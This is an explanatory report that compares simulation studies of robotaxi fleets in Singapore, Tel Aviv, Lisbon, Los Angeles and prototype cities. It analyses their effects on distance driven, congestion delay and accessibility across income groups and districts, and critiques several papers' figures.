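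Both studies use SimMobility. In the second, the program simulated 24 hours for 6.5 million residents, who made about 9 million trips on a network with 3,175 kilometres of road, 730 bus lines and 26 rail lines. It also simulated 665,929 freight trips. One run had no AMoD. In the other three, residents could book an AMoD ride at 75%, 100% or 125% of the taxi fare, either for the whole journey or to get to a railway station. Riders who agreed to share paid a quarter less. Oh and colleagues used taxi fares as the benchmark partly because taxis and ride-hailing charge almost the same per kilometre in Singapore (S$0.55 and S$0.50).

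Even the largest AMoD fleet, 43,000 cars at the lowest fare, would be smaller than Singapore's private-hire fleet, which had more than 59,000 cars in December 2024 (ITS Singapore, 2025). The city also had over 13,000 taxis and 660,339 private cars.

| | No AMoD | 125% of taxi fare | 100% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMoD cars | none | 27,000 | 33,000 | 43,000 |
| Passenger trips per day | 8,991,057 | 8,994,926 | 8,992,168 | 8,995,544 |
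| Share of trips by AMoD, door to door | 0% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of trips by bus or rail | 48.5% | 46.1% | 45.6% | 44.6% |
| Vehicle-kilometres per day (million) | 31.78 | 35.51 | 36.65 | 37.65 |
| Most vehicles on the road at once | 131,689 | 143,155 | 150,274 | 150,778 |
| Most vehicle-kilometres in an hour (million) | 4.19 | 4.42 | 4.47 | 4.55 |

Daily vehicle-kilometres rose by 11.8–18.5%, and the peak number of vehicles on the road rose by 8.7–14.5%. The maximum distance driven in an hour rose less, by 5.6–8.8%, as the flattening curve of the MFD would suggest. Because it still rose, the network as a whole had not reached the point where adding vehicles reduces the total distance driven per hour, although parts of it may have.

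These effects came from a fleet equal to only 4–7% of the private cars that Singapore had in 2024.

### Where the extra driving came from

The total number of trips never rose by more than 4,487, or 0.05%, so induced demand does not explain the increase. The number of extra trips did not consistently rise or fall with the fare, since it was lowest at the middle fare. The extra trips may just be random variation between runs.

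Passenger flow, measured in passenger-kilometres per hour, was also about the same with AMoD as without it at each time of day. The city's vehicles therefore drove further to carry the same people about the same distance.

The main reason is that more than 55% of door-to-door AMoD trips replaced a journey by bus or rail. AMoD also brought some people to railway stations, but not enough to make up for the loss. At the lowest fare, buses and trains together lost about 345,000 trips a day, or 8% of the trips they carried without AMoD.

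Oh and colleagues estimate that around 4% of the replaced trips were by private car, 14% by taxi and 5% by ride-hailing. These figures are hard to reconcile with their results for each mode of travel. At the lowest fare, the private car share of all trips fell by 1.4 percentage points and the taxi share by only 0.6, which would fit better if the 4% and 14% were swapped. Either way, people who had been driving account for a small part of the demand. Much of the remainder probably came from walking, since the category that includes it lost two percentage points.

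Empty driving added to the total and used around 36% of the fleet's energy. It probably made up a slightly smaller share of the fleet's distance, because the study assumes that cars use more energy per kilometre on short trips. That share is somewhat lower than Waymo's in California.

In total, the fleet added 3.7 to 5.9 million vehicle-kilometres a day, or roughly 6 kilometres per AMoD ride, assuming each passenger who used AMoD to reach a train took one ride.

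Larger vehicles could reduce the distance driven. *A Simulation Study in Singapore Found That Automated Demand-Responsive Transit Could Reduce* (US Department of Transportation, 2025) summarises a related simulation of Singapore in 2030, in which AMoD taxis carried an average of 1.4 people and automated minibuses 5.1. Using minibuses instead of taxis cut vehicle distance by up to 50%. The rise in occupancy alone would cut it by 73% for the same passenger-kilometres, so detours and empty trips probably offset part of the benefit.

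### How much traffic slowed down

The MFD gives a rough estimate of speed at the peak. Dividing the greatest hourly distance by the greatest number of vehicles gives 31.8 kilometres an hour without AMoD (4,186,462 / 131,689). With AMoD, the estimate falls by about 3–6%, to 30.9 at the highest fare, 29.8 at the middle one and 30.2 at the lowest.

By the same figures, each vehicle added at the lowest fare slowed the others enough to cut their combined distance by 11 kilometres an hour. At the busiest moment there were 19,089 more vehicles, and they raised the total distance driven per hour by 366,644 kilometres, or 19 kilometres each. The average vehicle was covering 30 kilometres an hour, and the difference is the distance the other vehicles lost by slowing down.

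The two maxima used in this estimate may not occur at the same time. With a clockwise loop, the hourly distance tends to peak before the number of vehicles does. Dividing one maximum by the other then overstates the speed at the worst moment, and the error probably grows with congestion. The estimated speed is also slightly lower at the middle fare than at the lowest, even though the middle fare has fewer vehicles, which also suggests that the method is imprecise.

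Oh and colleagues also measured speed directly, as the ratio of each vehicle's speed over its trip to what it would have been on empty roads. Without AMoD, this ratio was about 0.65 in the morning peak and 0.8 in the evening. AMoD lowered it by 8–11.9% in the morning and 7.8–9.7% in the evening. These figures are a better estimate than the fall of 3–6%, which depends on combining two maxima and is probably too small.

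Average delay, meaning the extra time a vehicle needs compared with empty roads, rose by 7.8–15% in the morning and 20–23% in the evening. The evening percentages look worse partly because there was less delay to begin with:

| | Delay without AMoD | Increase with AMoD | Extra time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning peak | 5.2 minutes | 7.8–15% | 24–47 seconds |
| Evening peak | 3.7 minutes | 20–23% | 44–51 seconds |

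The speed ratio suggests a larger loss in the morning. A drive that takes 10 minutes on empty roads takes 15.4 minutes at a ratio of 0.65. If the ratio drops by 8–11.9%, the drive takes 1.3 to 2.1 minutes longer. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the ratio describes the worst part of the peak, while the delay is an average over a longer period.

Traffic also recovered more slowly after the peak with AMoD. Without AMoD, Singapore's traffic covered up to 549,065 fewer kilometres an hour after the morning peak than before it with the same number of vehicles on the road, a gap of about 13% of the maximum. AMoD widened this gap to around 650,000 kilometres an hour. In the evening, AMoD widened it from 386,942 to between 547,930 and 591,355, an increase of 42–53%, which may help explain why evening delay rose by a larger percentage.

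Oh and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to more uneven congestion, which they measured as the standard deviation of density across stretches of road. At about eight in the morning, the standard deviation reached 88 vehicles per kilometre without AMoD and 97–102 with it. Average density peaked at only about 41 vehicles per kilometre without AMoD and 45–47 with it. A standard deviation more than twice the average means that a few roads were packed while most were fairly clear. An average delay of under a minute can therefore include some people who lost several minutes and others who lost none.

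### Is the effect large?

A commuter whose drive takes 47 seconds longer may not notice, since traffic varies by more than that from day to day. The increase matters more to a city, because it affects millions of trips and leaves less room for traffic to grow. The service that causes it also handles less than a tenth of all trips.

People who switched from public transport saved much more time per trip than others lost. Without AMoD, an average journey took 43.9 minutes by bus and 38.5 by rail, including walking and waiting. In the 2021 study, switching to AMoD cut these passengers' journey times by 48–55% if they rode alone and 37–45% if they shared. People who switched from cars and taxis took 41–44% longer alone and 64–75% longer in a shared ride, largely because they had to wait.

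A rough calculation suggests that residents saved time overall at the lowest fare. At least 439,000 trips a day moved from public transport to AMoD. If each became 15 minutes shorter, the saving would be about 110,000 hours. About 4.1 million trips were still made by bus, car, taxi or ride-hailing. If all of these, including those outside the peaks, took 51 seconds longer, the loss would be about 58,000 hours. Longer journeys for former car and taxi users and delays to freight would narrow the difference but probably not reverse it.

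Passengers who save time by using AMoD also pay more, since an 8-kilometre ride costs about S$9 even at the lowest fare, far more than the bus. Other road users lose time and receive nothing in return. The delay figures are averages per vehicle, so a full bus may count no more than a car with one person in it. Oh and colleagues suggest that passenger flow was maintained because people moved from slower services unaffected by congestion to faster ones that it affects. Trains are unaffected by road congestion, but buses use the same roads as other vehicles.

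### What the model assumed

The amount of added traffic depends heavily on how willing people are to ride in a driverless car. The survey behind the model suggested that, all else equal, people in Singapore prefer AMoD to ride-hailing because they like new technology and, in the survey, could assume the cars were safe. Even at 125% of the taxi fare, simulated residents used AMoD more than three times as often as taxis. If real passengers were less enthusiastic, the fleet would take fewer people from buses and trains and add less traffic.

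The fares have the opposite effect on the results. They are much higher than in other SimMobility studies, so the near absence of induced demand in Singapore is weak evidence of what would happen if automation made rides very cheap.

The second study describes no gain in road capacity from automation. Some engineers expect driverless cars to follow each other more closely, which would fit more of them on the same road. The gain would have to be very large to cancel out the extra traffic. At the lowest fare, the service added about 19,000 cars at the peak, so its 43,000 AMoD cars would have to take up no more room than about 24,000 ordinary ones. Each AMoD car could use only about 56% of the space of an ordinary car, and less if part of the fleet was parked at the time.

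Singapore already controls cars more strictly than almost any other city. *Congestion Control in Singapore* (2020) describes 93 overhead gantries that charge passing vehicles on busy roads and around the central business district. The scheme remains in force, and the Land Transport Authority's *Base ERP Rate Table* (2026) sets the same rates for taxis as for private cars. Singapore has also kept vehicle population growth at zero since 2018 (*Keynote Speech by Senior Minister of State for Transport Dr Amy Khor*, 2024).

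The second study doesn't state whether simulated drivers pay the road charges, but its model keeps car ownership fixed, which resembles a strict limit on private cars. The model's travel choices are based on data from 2012, when Singapore already had road pricing and a vehicle quota, so those controls probably influence the run without AMoD at least indirectly. Oh and colleagues list vehicle quotas and congestion pricing among the measures they would like to test.

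The AMoD fleet had no such limits. Its size followed demand, and the scenarios included no cap, special charge or duty to support public transport. In the first study, Oh and colleagues concluded that "an unregulated introduction of AMOD can cause significant increases in network congestion" and in vehicle-kilometres. They said the results were relevant to dense cities that depend on public transport, and that AMoD might instead relieve traffic through more ride-sharing, lower car ownership and better links to trains.

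Singapore's current rules might not allow the simulated deployment. If the ban on growth in the number of vehicles also covers robotaxis, an operator could add 27,000 to 43,000 of them only as other vehicles left the road.

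## Why traffic results differ between cities and studies

The simulated fleet in Singapore added 12–18% to the distance driven and made traffic somewhat slower. In simulations of other cities, the effect ranges from a barely noticeable slowdown to trips that take nearly 50% longer, and in a few, traffic eases. Some of this variation comes from differences between the cities, but more comes from the studies' assumptions about who rides, whether they share trips, and what happens to private cars.

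### Three prototype cities

*Evaluating the systemic effects of automated mobility-on-demand services* (Oke, Akkinepally and colleagues, 2020) used SimMobility to simulate two car-dependent prototype cities. One is sprawling, with Baltimore's road network and little public transport. The other is denser, with Boston's road network and about a tenth of trips made by public transport. In both, automated mobility-on-demand took riders from public transport and increased vehicle-kilometres and congestion.

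MIT Energy Initiative (2019) gives figures for these two types of city and a third type, a dense city with Singapore's road network where public transport carries nearly 40% of trips. In every scenario, AMoD replaces taxis and ride-hailing at half the taxi fare, pooled rides cost 30% less than solo ones, and the fleet is large enough to meet demand. One scenario also removes all buses and trains. Another links AMoD to rail by subsidising rides to and from stations and limiting other rides to short trips. A further scenario, used only for the transit city, cuts household car ownership by 25%.

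The congestion measure is the travel time index, which is the actual travel time divided by the time the same trip would take on empty roads. All changes are relative to the city without AMoD:

| City | Scenario | Trips | Vehicle-kilometres | Travel time index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprawling car city | AMoD added | +4% | +9% | +9% |
| | Public transport removed | +4% | +14% | +12% |
| | AMoD linked to rail | +3% | +13% | +9% |
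| Dense car city | AMoD added | +2% | +26% | +43% |
| | Public transport removed | +1% | +39% | +66% |
| | AMoD linked to rail | +2% | +29% | +36% |
| Dense transit city | AMoD added | about 0 | +29% | +8% |
| | AMoD linked to rail | about 0 | +8% | +9% |
| | AMoD added, fewer private cars | about 0 | +13% | +8% |

After AMoD is introduced, a drive that would take 20 minutes on empty roads goes from 22 minutes to 24 in the sprawling city, from 28 to 30 in the transit city, and from 23 to 32 in the dense car city. The MIT Energy Initiative's summary calls the change in the dense car city a mild increase in congestion, which is hard to reconcile with almost ten extra minutes.

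The dense car city also shows that attracting motorists is not enough to reduce traffic. On-demand services' share of trips there rose from 4% to 13%, and seven of those nine percentage points came from private cars. In the transit city, their share rose by four points, only 1.5 of which came from private cars.

In the sprawling city, nearly two-thirds of the car trips that disappeared had been made in a car with other people. If a teenager who used to ride with a parent takes a robotaxi instead, the parent may still make the same drive. Private-car mileage fell by 14%, but total mileage rose by 9%. If taxis and ride-hailing originally accounted for 5% of mileage, the same as their share of trips, robotaxis must have accounted for about a quarter of the new total while serving 13% of trips.

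The two publications disagree on whether linking AMoD to public transport reduces the distance vehicles travel in the dense car city. Oke and colleagues conclude that it reduces both distance and congestion. In the MIT Energy Initiative's figures, congestion also falls, but vehicle-kilometres rise by 29% with the link, compared with 26% without it.

### Distance is a poor guide to delay

The transit city had the largest percentage increase in driving, 29%, but the smallest increase in travel time. This is partly because people there drive little to begin with, so the increase amounts to only 10 million kilometres a day, or less than 2 kilometres per resident.

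That can't be the whole explanation, because the city's roads were already the most congested of the three. The Bureau of Public Roads formula gives a rough check. If the extra driving were spread evenly over the existing traffic, the formula would predict these changes in the travel time index:

| City | Predicted by the formula | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Sprawling car city | +4% | +9% |
| Dense car city | +17% | +43% |
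| Dense transit city | +50% | +8% |

The formula ranks the two dense cities in the wrong order. In the dense car city, the robotaxis probably concentrated on roads that were already full, where queues spread to other streets. In the transit city, much of the extra driving may have been on quieter roads or outside peak hours. The vehicle-kilometre figures also leave out buses, so total traffic in the transit city grew by less than 29%. Linking AMoD to rail cut the increase in driving from 29% to 8% without making traffic any faster, which also suggests that much of the extra driving was not on congested roads.

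Rodier, Kaddoura and Chai (2022), in *How Can Automated Vehicles Increase Access to Marginalized Populations and Reduce Congestion*, used MATSim to simulate adding automated taxis to the Westside, an area of western Los Angeles County. Here too, driving increased much more than traffic slowed, with vehicle-miles up about 20% and average speed down only 2%. The traffic model may partly explain this gap. MATSim represents roads as queues, so cars generally keep to the free-flow speed until a road reaches capacity, whereas SimMobility slows them gradually as density rises.

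The increase in distance traveled is a more consistent finding than the increase in delay. Two studies can agree on the added distance and still differ widely on the added delay.

### Tel Aviv in 2040

*Sustainable Automated Mobility-On-Demand Strategies in Dense Urban Areas* (Nahmias-Biran, Dadashev and Levi, 2023) models a future Tel Aviv with 3.5 million residents, three metro lines and three light rail lines. Public transport carries 31% of trips in the model, up from 8% in 2017. The study combines SimMobility's model of travel demand with Aimsun, a commercial traffic simulator, and again sets AMoD fares at half the taxi fare.

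The number of trips rose by just 0.3%, but morning travel times rose by 4%. Linking automated mobility-on-demand (AMoD) to rail reduced the travel-time increase only to 3.8%. With 25% fewer household cars, the increase was 0.6%. One passage in the paper describes this scenario as reducing congestion, but travel times still rose slightly.

Traffic slowed only slightly, but the way people travel changed a lot. Car trips fell by 2.5% and public transport trips by 3.4%, while walking and cycling trips fell by 34%. Given each mode's share of the city's 10.5 million daily trips, that is about 850,000 fewer trips on foot or by bicycle, compared with roughly 100,000 fewer each by car and public transport. About four-fifths of the people who switched to robotaxis would therefore otherwise have walked or cycled.

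The model probably understates the traffic these people would cause. It omits local streets and trips of up to 1.5 kilometres, the ones people most often walk. It also leaves out freight, and its fleet doesn't rebalance empty cars.

Another problem is that Nahmias-Biran and colleagues fixed the fleet at 9,723 cars in every scenario, based on the number of taxis in each city of the region. Demand came to about 1.07 million AMoD trips a day, or 110 per car. At 33 rides per car, WeRide's record for one day, the whole fleet could complete about 320,000 rides, or 30% of the simulated demand. Pooling would help, but a company that served everyone would need many more cars, and they would add more than 4% to travel times.

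### When a fleet relieves traffic

The best-known case that shared vehicles can ease traffic comes from simulations of Lisbon in which they replace every private car. Martinez and Viegas (2017), cited in *Shared Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Service Design* (2019), modelled such a system. In these simulations, people travelling in the same direction ride together, so far fewer vehicles are on the road and traffic eases.

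Replacing every car isn't enough to produce this result. The Prague fleet also replaced all private-car trips, and driving rose by about 60%. In a simulation of Berlin by Bischoff and Maciejewski, robotaxis replaced all private cars, and their empty trips increased total travel time by 17% (cited in Dadashev and Nahmias-Biran, *Optimizing Automated Mobility on-Demand Operation with Markovian Model*).

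The earlier formula for empty driving can be extended to show what makes the difference. As before, e is the share of the fleet's distance driven empty and o is the average number of passengers over the rest. Let b be the number of people in an average private car, and c the share of the fleet's passenger-kilometres that people would otherwise have travelled by private car. If the remaining passengers would have walked, taken a bus that runs anyway or stayed at home, the net distance added for each passenger-kilometre is:

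1 / (o(1 − e)) − c / b

The first term is the distance the fleet drives, and the second is the driving it replaces. The examples below assume that private cars carry 1.5 people, that the fleet drives a quarter of its distance empty, and that pooling requires no detours.

| Fleet | o | c | Net kilometres added per passenger-kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rides, all passengers from cars | 1.5 | 100% | +0.22 |
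| Pooled rides, all passengers from cars | 3 | 100% | −0.22 |
| Pooled rides, half the passengers from cars | 3 | 50% | +0.11 |

If all robotaxi passengers used to drive, pooling turns an increase in traffic into a reduction. If half of them used to travel another way, traffic increases even with pooling. The Lisbon result depends on both pooling and drawing passengers from private cars, and replacing all private cars helps with both. It ensures that a large share of passengers are former drivers, and it gives the operator enough requests to usually match two or more people going the same way.

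In the simulation of Los Angeles by Rodier and colleagues, driving rose by about 20% when pooling was cheap but optional. Up to four people could share a ride for 15 cents a mile, with a minimum fare of $2. Fuel for a private car cost about 16 cents a mile in the model, so over longer distances the pooled ride cost less than the petrol. Travel by public transport fell by about half, as the low fare attracted the people whose trips had added the least traffic.

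Congestion can ease even when travellers choose how to travel, provided they cannot drive their own cars, as in Nguyen-Phuoc and colleagues' simulated ban on private cars. The results of the replacement studies therefore depend more on removing private cars than on fixing the list of trips, though the fixed list also makes the results look better.

### A fleet that has to cover its costs

Most of these studies choose a fare and then estimate how many people would use the service. *Automated Mobility on Demand* (Hörl, Becker and Axhausen, 2020) instead simulates a fleet in Zurich that has to cover its costs. This links the fare to the number of cars and passengers, so the modeller can't assume that rides are cheap and cars always nearby.

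Suppose a robotaxi costs $80 a day to own, clean and insure, plus $0.30 for each kilometre it drives, and an average ride requires 9 kilometres of driving, including the empty part. The running cost is $2.70 per ride. With 40 rides a day, the daily cost adds $2 per ride, so the fare must be $4.70. If the operator doubles the fleet to shorten waiting times but ridership stays the same, each car makes 20 rides and the fare rises to $6.70. Some people will then stop using the service, which raises the cost for those who remain. A bigger fleet covers its cost only if the shorter waits attract enough new passengers.

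The need to cover costs therefore limits both how much traffic a fleet can add and how many motorists it can attract. Dadashev and Nahmias-Biran report that, in an earlier simulation of Tel Aviv, AMoD had to cost 80% less than a taxi to compete effectively with private cars. If the operator can't afford to charge so little, its passengers will come mainly from modes other than private cars. In its summary of the Zurich study, the US Department of Transportation says that automated taxis may have mixed effects on urban areas.

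Robotaxi companies that are still losing money can charge fares below their costs for now, because their investors pay the rest. Studies that assume very low fares without checking whether they cover costs are in effect assuming that somebody will keep subsidizing the rides.

### The studies side by side

Each row below shows a city with AMoD added and no other policy, except where the fleet replaces all private cars. "By choice" means that travellers choose between AMoD, private cars, public transport and walking.

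| Study | What the fleet replaces | Can demand change? | Pooled rides | Gain in road capacity | Distance driven | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Energy Initiative, sprawling car city | Taxis and ride-hailing; other trips by choice | Yes | Optional | None reported | +9% | Travel time +9% |
| MIT Energy Initiative, dense car city | Same | Yes | Optional | None reported | +26% | Travel time +43% |
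| MIT Energy Initiative, dense transit city | Same | Yes | Optional | None reported | +29% | Travel time +8% |
| Nahmias-Biran and colleagues, Tel Aviv | Same | Yes | Optional | None | Rises | Morning travel time +4% |
| Rodier and colleagues, Los Angeles | Trips by choice | Mode, route and departure time | Optional | None reported | About +20% | Average speed −2% |
| Oh and colleagues, Singapore | Trips by choice | Yes | Optional | None reported | +12–18% | Morning delay +8–15% |
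| Fiedler and colleagues, Prague | All private-car trips | No | No | None | About +60% | More cars on busy roads |
| Martinez and Viegas, Lisbon | All private cars | No | Yes | – | Falls | Falls |

The delay figures are not directly comparable because a travel time index includes the time the trip would take on empty roads, while Oh and colleagues' measure counts only the extra time. In the sprawling city, a 9% rise in the index means that the extra time doubled, from 10% to 20% of the empty-road time. In the dense car city, the extra time grew almost fivefold.

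### Could driverless cars use less road space?

Some engineers expect driverless cars to follow each other more closely, which could ease traffic whether or not passengers pool their rides. The number of cars a lane can carry in an hour is 3,600 divided by the average gap between them in seconds, measured from one front bumper to the next. A two-second gap allows 1,800 cars an hour, and a 1.33-second gap allows about 2,700.

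The capacity gain is much smaller if only some of the cars are automated. When one car in ten keeps a gap of 1.33 seconds and the others keep two seconds, the average gap is 1.93 seconds and capacity rises by 3.5%. With one car in four, the gain is about 9%. That would be just enough to offset the extra driving in the sprawling prototype city, where robotaxis drive about a quarter of the total distance. The dense car city would need about 26% more road capacity to absorb its extra driving, and more if that driving is concentrated on the busiest roads.

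Driverless cars that follow each other closely would increase capacity less on city streets than on motorways, because traffic lights, crossings and cars stopping for passengers limit capacity in cities. Privately owned driverless cars could follow each other just as closely, so the gain would come from automation rather than from the on-demand service.

Additional traffic would fill some of the new road capacity. In simulations of the Seattle region by Childress and others (2015), cited in *Who benefits from AVs?* by Nahmias-Biran and colleagues, higher road capacity and more pleasant journeys could greatly increase vehicle-miles. Rodier and colleagues likewise found in their review of earlier work that shorter gaps between vehicles would make car travel faster and so encourage more of it.

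The studies that found more traffic do not report any such gain in capacity. The Tel Aviv model explicitly treats a robotaxi as an ordinary car. If robotaxis turned out to need much less road space, these studies would overstate the delay, but probably not the distance driven.

### Which assumptions fit today's robotaxis

Current services resemble the scenarios in which passengers can choose between AMoD, private cars, public transport and other modes. Waymo's share of empty miles in California is also at least as high as in most of the simulations.

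The studies assume different fares. The MIT Energy Initiative and Tel Aviv studies set robotaxi fares at half the taxi fare. The Singapore study uses higher fares, which are closer to current ones, since robotaxi rides today are not clearly cheaper than ride-hailing.

Sources disagree about how robotaxi passengers would otherwise have travelled. Sarah Kaufman of New York University, cited by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, says projections show riders switching almost one-for-one from Uber and taxis in the cities where Waymo operates. YipitData's receipts from Uber customers suggest otherwise. If Kaufman is right, today's robotaxis add little traffic beyond any difference in empty driving.

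The Lisbon scenario resembles current services least. Waymo averages 1.2 to 1.5 passengers, and 41% of its miles were empty in its best quarter. With that share of empty miles, a fleet that drew all its passengers from private cars carrying 1.5 people would have to average more than 2.5 passengers to reduce the distance driven.

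## Who gains, by income and by place of residence

Only the people who ride in a robotaxi fleet get its cheaper or quicker trips, but any traffic it adds slows everyone on the roads. Some residents can therefore gain while others lose. Average delay doesn't show who gains and who loses, so researchers compare changes in accessibility between income groups and districts.

### Three prototype cities

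Nahmias-Biran and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 for the three types of prototype city that the MIT Energy Initiative also studied. Residents use cars for 86% of trips in the sprawling car city, 79% in the dense car city and 32% in the dense transit city. In one scenario, anyone can book an AMoD ride to anywhere at half the taxi fare. In the other, a subsidy cuts the price of shared AMoD rides to and from railway stations by 20%, and all other AMoD rides must be short and local.

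| City | Scenario | Cost per trip, centre | Cost per trip, outskirts | Access, centre | Access, outskirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprawling car city | Half the taxi fare | −$1.16 | +$0.30 | Small gain | Large gain |
| | Feeding rail | −$0.90 | +$0.60 | Large loss | Large gain |
| Dense car city | Half the taxi fare | +$0.40 | −$0.70 | Small loss | Small gain |
| | Feeding rail | No clear trend | No clear trend | Mixed, small loss overall | Mixed, small loss overall |
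| Dense transit city | Half the taxi fare | About $0.05 either way | About $0.05 either way | Mixed, small loss overall | Mixed, small loss overall |
| | Feeding rail | About $0.10 either way | About $0.10 either way | Mixed, large loss overall | Mixed, large loss overall |

In the dense, car-dependent city, the new service increased congestion in the centre, and cheaper rides could not make up for the slower traffic. On-demand cars improved options more for people on the outskirts because their existing transport was worse.

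Although residents on the outskirts of the sprawling city spent more per trip, they gained the most access, because they travelled far and the service was better than before.

The poorer result in the dense car city when AMoD feeds rail more likely comes from the rule that limits other rides to short trips than from congestion. The rule takes away the direct ride across town, and losing an option lowers accessibility. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues blame congestion, but that explanation is doubtful because the MIT Energy Initiative found that travel times there rose less with the rail link (36%) than without it (43%).

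In the sprawling city, the service also attracted different income groups in the two scenarios. When AMoD was half price, the two lowest income groups added the fewest trips. A 10-kilometre ride still cost $7.80, which may have been too much for them. When AMoD fed the railway, the highest income group added the fewest trips, and its growth was a third to a half of that in other groups. In the dense car city, people on lower incomes added more trips in both scenarios.

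Working-age adults made most of the new trips in the sprawling city under the half-fare scenario, and people over 64 made 8%. With the rail link, people under 20 made 34% of the new trips, mostly short rides to stations. Older people found that service less useful because it no longer took them to their destination.

### A narrower gap can leave everyone worse off

Nahmias-Biran and colleagues call an outcome equity-oriented if it reduces gaps in accessibility, particularly for disadvantaged groups. They conclude that dense transit cities can achieve the "most equity-oriented outcomes", especially when AMoD feeds rail, even though accessibility fell overall in their transit city and fell further with the rail link.

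A city that looks only at the gap in how much people in the centre and on the outskirts benefit from transport could choose a change that leaves everybody worse off. Suppose the transport system is worth $20 a day to people in the centre and $12 to people on the outskirts. Congestion that cuts these values to $16 and $11 would shrink the gap from $8 to $5, while a new service that raises them to $26 and $16 would widen it to $10, even though everybody gains.

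The evidence that AMoD narrowed the gap in the transit city is also thin. The researchers explain that its gaps were small largely because it already had good public transport. They report accessibility by district, not by income, and they found no clear link between income and district in any of the three cities. Their results by income cover how much people travel and by what means. In the transit city, new trips made up about 0.2% of the total, with no clear difference between income groups. Low-income residents travelled further by taxi, ride-hailing and AMoD than richer ones. But that alone doesn't show better access, since someone may pay for a car ride because the bus has become too slow.

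Ratios can mislead in the same way. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) compares the jobs people can reach by public transport within 45 or 60 minutes with the jobs they can reach by car. If traffic slows drivers, a ratio calculated with current driving times rises even though nobody can reach more jobs.

The 2021 paper also contradicts itself in several places. It describes AMoD as more expensive in the dense car city than in the sprawling one, but gives fares of $0.80 per kilometre for the dense city and $1.10 for the sprawling one. These fares are probably swapped, because half the listed taxi fare for a 7-kilometre trip is $1.06 per kilometre in the dense city and $0.82 in the sprawling one. According to the text, people in the centre of the sprawling city saved $0.90 on short trips when AMoD fed rail, but the summary table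 shows their costs rising. The paper also attributes higher spending in the centre of the dense car city to less carpooling in one passage and to more carpooling in another.

Some of the results on demand are also hard to reconcile. Most income groups in the sprawling city reportedly made about 16% more trips, but the MIT Energy Initiative puts the increase for that type of city as a whole at 4%. Working-age adults supposedly generated 20 times as much new demand as other age groups, but if people over 64 made 8% of the new trips, working-age adults can have made at most 11.5 times as many as they did. These problems make the exact figures unreliable, but they don't affect the contrast between centre and outskirts in the dense car city, on which the text and the table agree.

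### Low-income residents in the Singapore test bed

Nahmias-Biran and colleagues had earlier reported accessibility by income for the virtual city of 351,000 people modelled on Singapore. In one scenario, AMoD replaced all taxis and ride-hailing across the city. In the other, it ran only in the business district, which private cars, motorcycles, taxis and ride-hailing could no longer enter. These are the median changes for five of the eleven income groups:

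| Monthly income (S$) | City-wide AMoD, minutes | City-wide AMoD, S$ | AMoD in the centre only, minutes | AMoD in the centre only, S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | +25 | +1.3 | +13 | +0.7 |
| 1,001–1,499 | +3.7 | +0.6 | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| 2,500–2,999 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| 5,000–5,999 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| 8,000 or more | −1.3 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −3.3 |

City-wide automated mobility-on-demand (AMoD) helped people on low incomes most, whether the benefit was measured in dollars or minutes. Restricting the centre hurt everyone except the poorest group. In dollars, richer residents lost more, so the gap between income groups narrowed. In minutes, among the groups that lost, the second-poorest lost the most and the richest lost the least. A city could therefore call the same policy fair or unfair depending on which unit it used.

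Several features of the test bed make its city-wide result more favourable than the one for the prototype transit city. Its AMoD fares were about a quarter of the taxi fare, compared with half in the transit city. On-demand services' share of travel rose only from about 12% to 12.7%, while it rose by four percentage points in the transit city. The fleet stayed at 5,000 vehicles but served 80% of requests once automated, up from 57%, so much of the gain may have come from better dispatching.

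The virtual city also has little congestion. Its average car trip covered 5.7 kilometres in 5.2 minutes, or about 66 kilometres an hour. With city-wide AMoD, the speed was about 59. That drop adds little time to a short trip, but the same drop would add much more in a real city centre at rush hour, where traffic is already slow.

The results by district are less clear. The median resident gained minutes in 23 of the 24 districts but lost dollars in 15, although no income group lost dollars. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues suggest that some people moved from public transport to AMoD and paid more, but a voluntary switch can't lower accessibility, which already weighs the fare against the better ride. The losses may instead come from the very uneven values in their data, which led them to trim half of it before plotting.

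The one district that lost minutes is remote and had relied heavily on ride-hailing. When AMoD became available everywhere, its residents had to compete with residents of other remote districts for the same cars.

### Job access in Southern California

*Quantifying the employment accessibility benefits of shared automated vehicle mobility services* (Ahmed, Hyland and colleagues, 2020) estimates what robotaxis would be worth to commuters in the six counties around Los Angeles. It sorts workers into four groups by age, sex, education and household income, and models where people in each group work and how they get there, before and after robotaxis become available at $0.30 a mile with a five-minute wait.

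The median gain per work trip was $9.09 for workers aged 25 or under, $8.48 for low-income workers, $6.86 for middle-income workers and $6.34 for high-income workers, who mostly have degrees. Ahmed and colleagues call the differences modest but conclude that young and low-income workers benefit most.

That ranking depends on a questionable step in the conversion to dollars. For each possible workplace, the model calculates a logsum for the ways of commuting there, multiplies it by a coefficient for how strongly commuting options affect where a group works, and adds other features of the workplace. Ahmed and colleagues combine the results for all workplaces in a second logsum and divide it by 0.088, the effect of one dollar on the choice of how to commute. They don't adjust this figure for the coefficient. If every possible commute became $1 cheaper, each worker should gain $1, but their formula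 gives a gain of only 37 cents for a high-income worker and 55 cents for a low-income worker.

Dividing each group's gain by its coefficient corrects this and reverses the order:

| Group | Median gain as published | Coefficient | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | $6.34 | 0.371 | $17.09 |
| Middle income | $6.86 | 0.427 | $16.07 |
| Low income | $8.48 | 0.554 | $15.31 |
| Young | $9.09 | 0.618 | $14.71 |

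The corrected gains differ by only about 16%, so the safest reading is that the four groups benefit about equally.

The model also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, so a worker in a household earning under $25,000 a year would pay about $19.70 to save an hour of commuting, the same as a worker in a household earning over $200,000. If low-income workers would pay less, their gain in dollars is smaller than the model estimates. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (2023) instead compares income groups by expected utility, on the grounds that converting it to money biases the comparison. But utility has no natural unit, so it is hard to say whether equal changes in it mean the same to a rich person and a poor one.

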